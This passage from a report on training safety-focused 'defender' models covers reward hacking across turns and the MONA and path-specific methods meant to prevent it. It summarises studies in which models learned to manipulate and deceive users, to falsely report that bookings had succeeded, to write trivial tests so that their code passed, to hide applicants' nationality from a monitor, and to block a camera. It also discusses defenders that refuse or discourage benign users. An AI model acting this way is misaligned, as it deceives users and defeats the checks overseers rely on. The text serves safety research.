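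A fixed penalty still lets the model respond differently depending on its estimate of the user's intent. In the belief example, the defender answers at a belief of 0.18 and refuses at 0.31, with the same payoffs throughout. *Robust Critics* objects to any fixed trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness because the right balance depends on the user's intent, but a limit or penalty can stay the same for everyone if the defender estimates intent well.

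A limit on the average rate of harm can fail to restrain the defender when malicious users are rare. If only 1% of users are malicious, answering everyone in full causes harm in 0.4% of conversations, which a 1% limit would allow. The rarity of harm also makes the penalty unstable. At the 1% limit, a batch of 500 conversations contains five harmful ones on average but could easily contain two or eight, so the penalty would keep changing by chance.

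Developers can apply the same method to over-refusal. They could cap the share of benign users who leave without help and minimise harm within that cap, or set separate caps for ordinary users and people at risk. With simulated users, the trainer knows which group each user belongs to and can measure each group's rate directly, provided the simulated users can give up and leave.

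## Can rewarding early replies for later outcomes make a model less safe?

A defender that gets credit for everything after its first reply will learn whichever first reply leads to the highest final score. In the five-turn example, asking about the purpose of the request raises the score because it prevents harm. But a reply can also raise the score by influencing the user, the judge or the length of the conversation. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

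### Good and bad ways to raise a later score

Suppose the defender has a fourth option at turn one, telling every user that location sharing is unreliable and not worth setting up. Of the benign users, 70% drop the request and thank the model, and the judge wrongly counts them as helped. Another 25% insist and get real help. Of the malicious users, 2% get harmful help, the same as after a refusal.

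The measured value of this reply is 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.835, higher than the 0.71 for asking, but its true value is 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.205, lower than that of a refusal. Better credit assignment makes the problem worse. Training with a noisy method might never teach the defender to discourage users, but a perfect critic would assign the reply its full measured value of 0.835.

| What the early reply does | Why the later score rises | Wanted? |
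|---|---|---|
| Asks what the request is for | The defender knows more when it decides at turn five | Yes |
| Leaves out a dangerous detail | A malicious user has less to build on | Yes |
| Puts the user off a legitimate question | The user never makes a request that could go wrong | No |
| Flatters or misleads the user | The user gives better feedback | No |
| Ends the conversation or uses up its length | The hard turn never comes | No |

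Some behaviour could belong to either group. For example, a model is right to leave out a dangerous detail but wrong to leave out one the user needs. The final score reflects this difference only if the judge can distinguish the two cases.

### Long early replies that cut off later turns

Ma and colleagues describe a simple case from ShallowDefend, whose reward depends only on the last reply. When the text limit applied only to the whole conversation, the defender learned to write long replies to the easy early turns. These used up the limit, so its replies to the later, harder turns were cut off or missing.

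To fix this, the researchers capped the length of each reply, at 2,048 tokens in the final set-up. They say this closes the loophole. Six replies at the cap would still use up the whole 12,288-token budget, and training conversations have up to seven turns, but replies that long are probably rare.

Ma and colleagues give no figures for the exploit. It is also unclear how the defender learned it, because ShallowDefend updates the model only through the last reply. Perhaps a conversation that ran out of space ended on an easier turn, where the defender was more likely to earn the reward.

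The label version of the reward also requires a reply after the decision. Without this rule, the defender could exploit a loophole within a single turn by writing "refuse" and never answering. Developers can fix loopholes like these once they notice them, but a model's influence on its users may be much harder to notice.

### Manipulation learned from user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the test settings, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

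| Setting | Turns | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | 1 | Encourage harmful habits in users who wanted approval |
| Booking help when the booking tool fails | 2 | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | 2 | Leave out the dangers so that the user would go ahead |
| Political questions | 1 | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |

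The advice setting comes closest to assigning credit across turns. Simulated users who took the harmful action had a good experience and rated the later conversation more highly, so the model could get higher ratings by leading users to take that action. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background information and behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's. A developer who looks only at averages would miss the harm, which is particularly worrying for people at risk.

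Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. When a second model removed problematic conversations from the booking data, the defender stopped lying about bookings and steered users away from booking instead. Mixing in ordinary safety data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

These experiments don't show that longer-range credit makes manipulation worse. In two of the four settings, the model manipulated users in a single reply, with no later turn to influence. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but training was too unstable for the result to be reassuring. Testing the effect requires keeping the rewards the same and changing only whether earlier replies get credit for later rewards.

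### MONA: a forecast instead of later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) ran that comparison in *MONA*. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more steps together earn a high return that none of them could earn alone.

MONA takes the later rewards out of the return and adds an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be:

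$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the forecast, which the paper calls approval. The overseer can be a person, a team or another model. In the phone example, an overseer who reads turn one might score the question highly because knowing who owns the phone will matter later. The defender can then learn to ask, even though turn one receives no reward from turn five.

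This resembles Barto's idea of adding a critic's prediction to the immediate score. However, a critic learns from what happened after earlier replies, while MONA's overseer must judge the reply without observing its consequences.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA, training gives the model no incentive at turn one to control later states or rewards. The model still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its current reply. MONA therefore can't prevent flattery that works within one reply, such as the behaviour in Williams and colleagues' therapy setting.

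### What the experiments found

In two of MONA's three environments, Gemini 1.5 Flash completes a task in two steps. The ordinary and MONA versions receive the same rewards for each step and differ only in whether the reward for the second step also counts towards the first.

In the programming task, the model writes tests for a problem and then writes code that has to pass them. An automated judge checks whether the tests are correct but not whether they are thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For example, when asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote code that did better on independent tests. This pattern held over ten training runs of each method.

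In the loan task, the model summarises an application and then accepts or rejects the applicant based only on that summary. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicts the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predict it 70% of the time. Each decision earns +1 or −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

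With ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4 and received almost no penalties from the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA version scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

A defender also rereads its early replies in later turns, so rewarding those replies for later outcomes could in principle teach it to leave itself similar signals. The monitor probably didn't cause the concealment, though. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary version still hid them. They suspect the model was already inclined not to mention nationality before training.

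The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box fall in. An agent given ordinary training learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in for extra reward. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box. MONA also removed the hack from an agent that always used it at the start of training.

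*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces this contrast with the published code and also introduces forecasts that a model learns instead of forecasts constructed by the researchers. Repeating the two language-model experiments exactly would be harder, because Farquhar and colleagues could not share the details of how they trained Gemini. None of the three environments includes a user, so they don't test whether MONA prevents a defender from manipulating people.

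A fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, gave no clear result. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to make the agents collude. The agents tried colluding but didn't keep it up, so there was no hacking for MONA to prevent.

### When the forecast uses real outcomes

MONA loses its protection if the forecast comes from running the rest of the task. To test this in the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the decision from each summary and used the result as approval. The model in training learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen model's decisions, and nationality affected decisions again.

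Most of the methods that pass credit between turns estimate an action's value from its outcomes. REFUEL and FACTOR continue a conversation or task to measure how an action turns out, and ArCHer's critic learns from recorded outcomes. Using their estimates as the forecast in MONA would bring back the incentive that MONA is meant to remove.

Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways to construct the forecast, from safest to least safe. In the safest, overseers approve an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. In the second, overseers judge how useful the action will be to the model, without seeing what the model does next. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases. Later options rely on stronger predictors or simulations. The last plays out the whole task and is equivalent to ordinary training.

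### The cost in performance

A model trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than one trained the ordinary way, because MONA doesn't optimise for total reward. This is an advantage when the extra reward comes from hacking. The drawback is that the model won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which baffled expert players at first but turned out to be brilliant.

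MONA provably finds the best possible policy if the forecast equals the true future value under that policy. If the forecast instead reflects how an expert would do from the next state, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Both results assume perfect optimisation.

MONA also doesn't guarantee safety. A model can still take the first step of a hack because that step looks good in itself. Farquhar and colleagues also cite Richard Ngo's earlier criticism of myopic training and accept that a model may pursue hacks its training doesn't directly reward. For the systems of early 2025, they recommended improving monitoring first and using MONA only where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

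### Excluding some routes from credit

Developers could also keep later rewards but refuse credit for those that arrive by an unwanted route. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of a situation "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. They score an action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have after a default action:

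$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,G(a,\ Z_{\bar a})\,\big]$$

Here $a$ is the action under evaluation, $\bar a$ is the default action, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the delicate part as it would be after the default action. The action $a$ can still earn credit through its effects on everything else.

In the paper's illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. Treating the person's position as delicate means scoring the agent as if the person were still in the way, even after a push. Pushing then gains the agent nothing, so it takes the long path.

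They also tested the method on simulated users whose preferences shifted towards whatever a recommendation system showed them. The method slowed the shift without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but preferences still changed, even with random recommendations. It removes the incentive to influence people, but the influence can still be harmful. Its safety depends on what the paper calls stability, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to be bad.

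A developer training a defender would have to divide the user's reaction into parts. Asking about the user's purpose works because the user reveals something, so the model must still get credit for effects that come through what the user reveals. The user's trust in the model or willingness to continue might count as delicate, meaning the model should get no credit for effects that come through it. A simulator that stores these two parts separately could hold one fixed and let the other change. With real users, experiments alone can't identify these effects over more than one step.

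Excluding the wrong route would also cause harm. If the developer treats users' willingness to continue as delicate, the defender gets no credit for driving users away, but it also isn't penalized when a person at risk leaves after a cold refusal. Training would treat refused users as if they had stayed, so refusing could score better than asking, as it did with simulated users who never leave.

### Does MONA block the lesson of turn one?

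MONA stops the penalty at turn five from reaching turn one, where it would teach the defender to ask about purpose. The defender can still learn to ask, but only if the overseer anticipates the harm.

In the five-turn example, the overseer doesn't have to anticipate much of the harm. Suppose the overseer correctly predicts how many benign users will get help but foresees only a fraction of the harm, and that fraction is the same after either reply.

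| Share of later harm foreseen | Forecast for a full answer | Forecast for asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.855 | 0.81 |
| 15% | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| 50% | 0.655 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.455 | 0.71 |

Asking scores higher once the overseer foresees more than 15% of the harm. Someone who knows how abusive partners use tracking could probably foresee that much from the first message. It would be much harder when a user assembles a harmful project from five ordinary-looking questions. An overseer who saw no danger in the first question would approve a full answer every time, so the defender would learn to give one no matter how many conversations ended badly.

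When the overseer's forecasts are right on average, a model may even learn the lesson faster with MONA, because the forecasts leave out the chance events of the next four turns. If each forecast had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 31 scores per reply would be enough for the difference of 0.255 to reach two standard errors, compared with about 370 conversations when using final outcomes. But more scores would not correct a consistent error in the forecasts.

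### Choosing between them

Rewarding early replies for later outcomes is the better choice when the final score is hard to influence and the danger is hard to foresee. A simulator can come close to meeting these conditions if the trainer knows which simulated users are malicious, checks what help each one received, and lets them leave the conversation. The developer should then read a sample of the early replies that received the most credit, because replies that discourage users may look cautious in aggregate results.

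MONA is safer when the score depends on how satisfied the user seems, or when a judge's verdict depends on what the defender persuaded the user to say. This is especially true with vulnerable users, because a harmful strategy could affect too few people to show up in an average. MONA still needs an overseer who understands the risk, and separate protection against manipulation within a single reply.

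Farquhar and colleagues also describe a compromise that passes back rewards from a limited number of later steps and uses a forecast for the rest. In Camera Dropbox, raising the limit tended to improve performance but made hacking more common. In the phone example, a limit of one extra turn would let the defender learn from the user's answer to its question, but accounting for the harm at turn five would still depend on the forecast.

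A developer could also use outcomes to improve the overseer's instructions instead of training the defender on them. If failing to ask about ownership often led to harm in simulated conversations, people could examine why and add that lesson to the instructions. The overseer's approval of a particular reply would still not depend on what happened after it, so this seems compatible with MONA. It would be slower than training on the outcomes directly and would pass on only the lessons people could understand.
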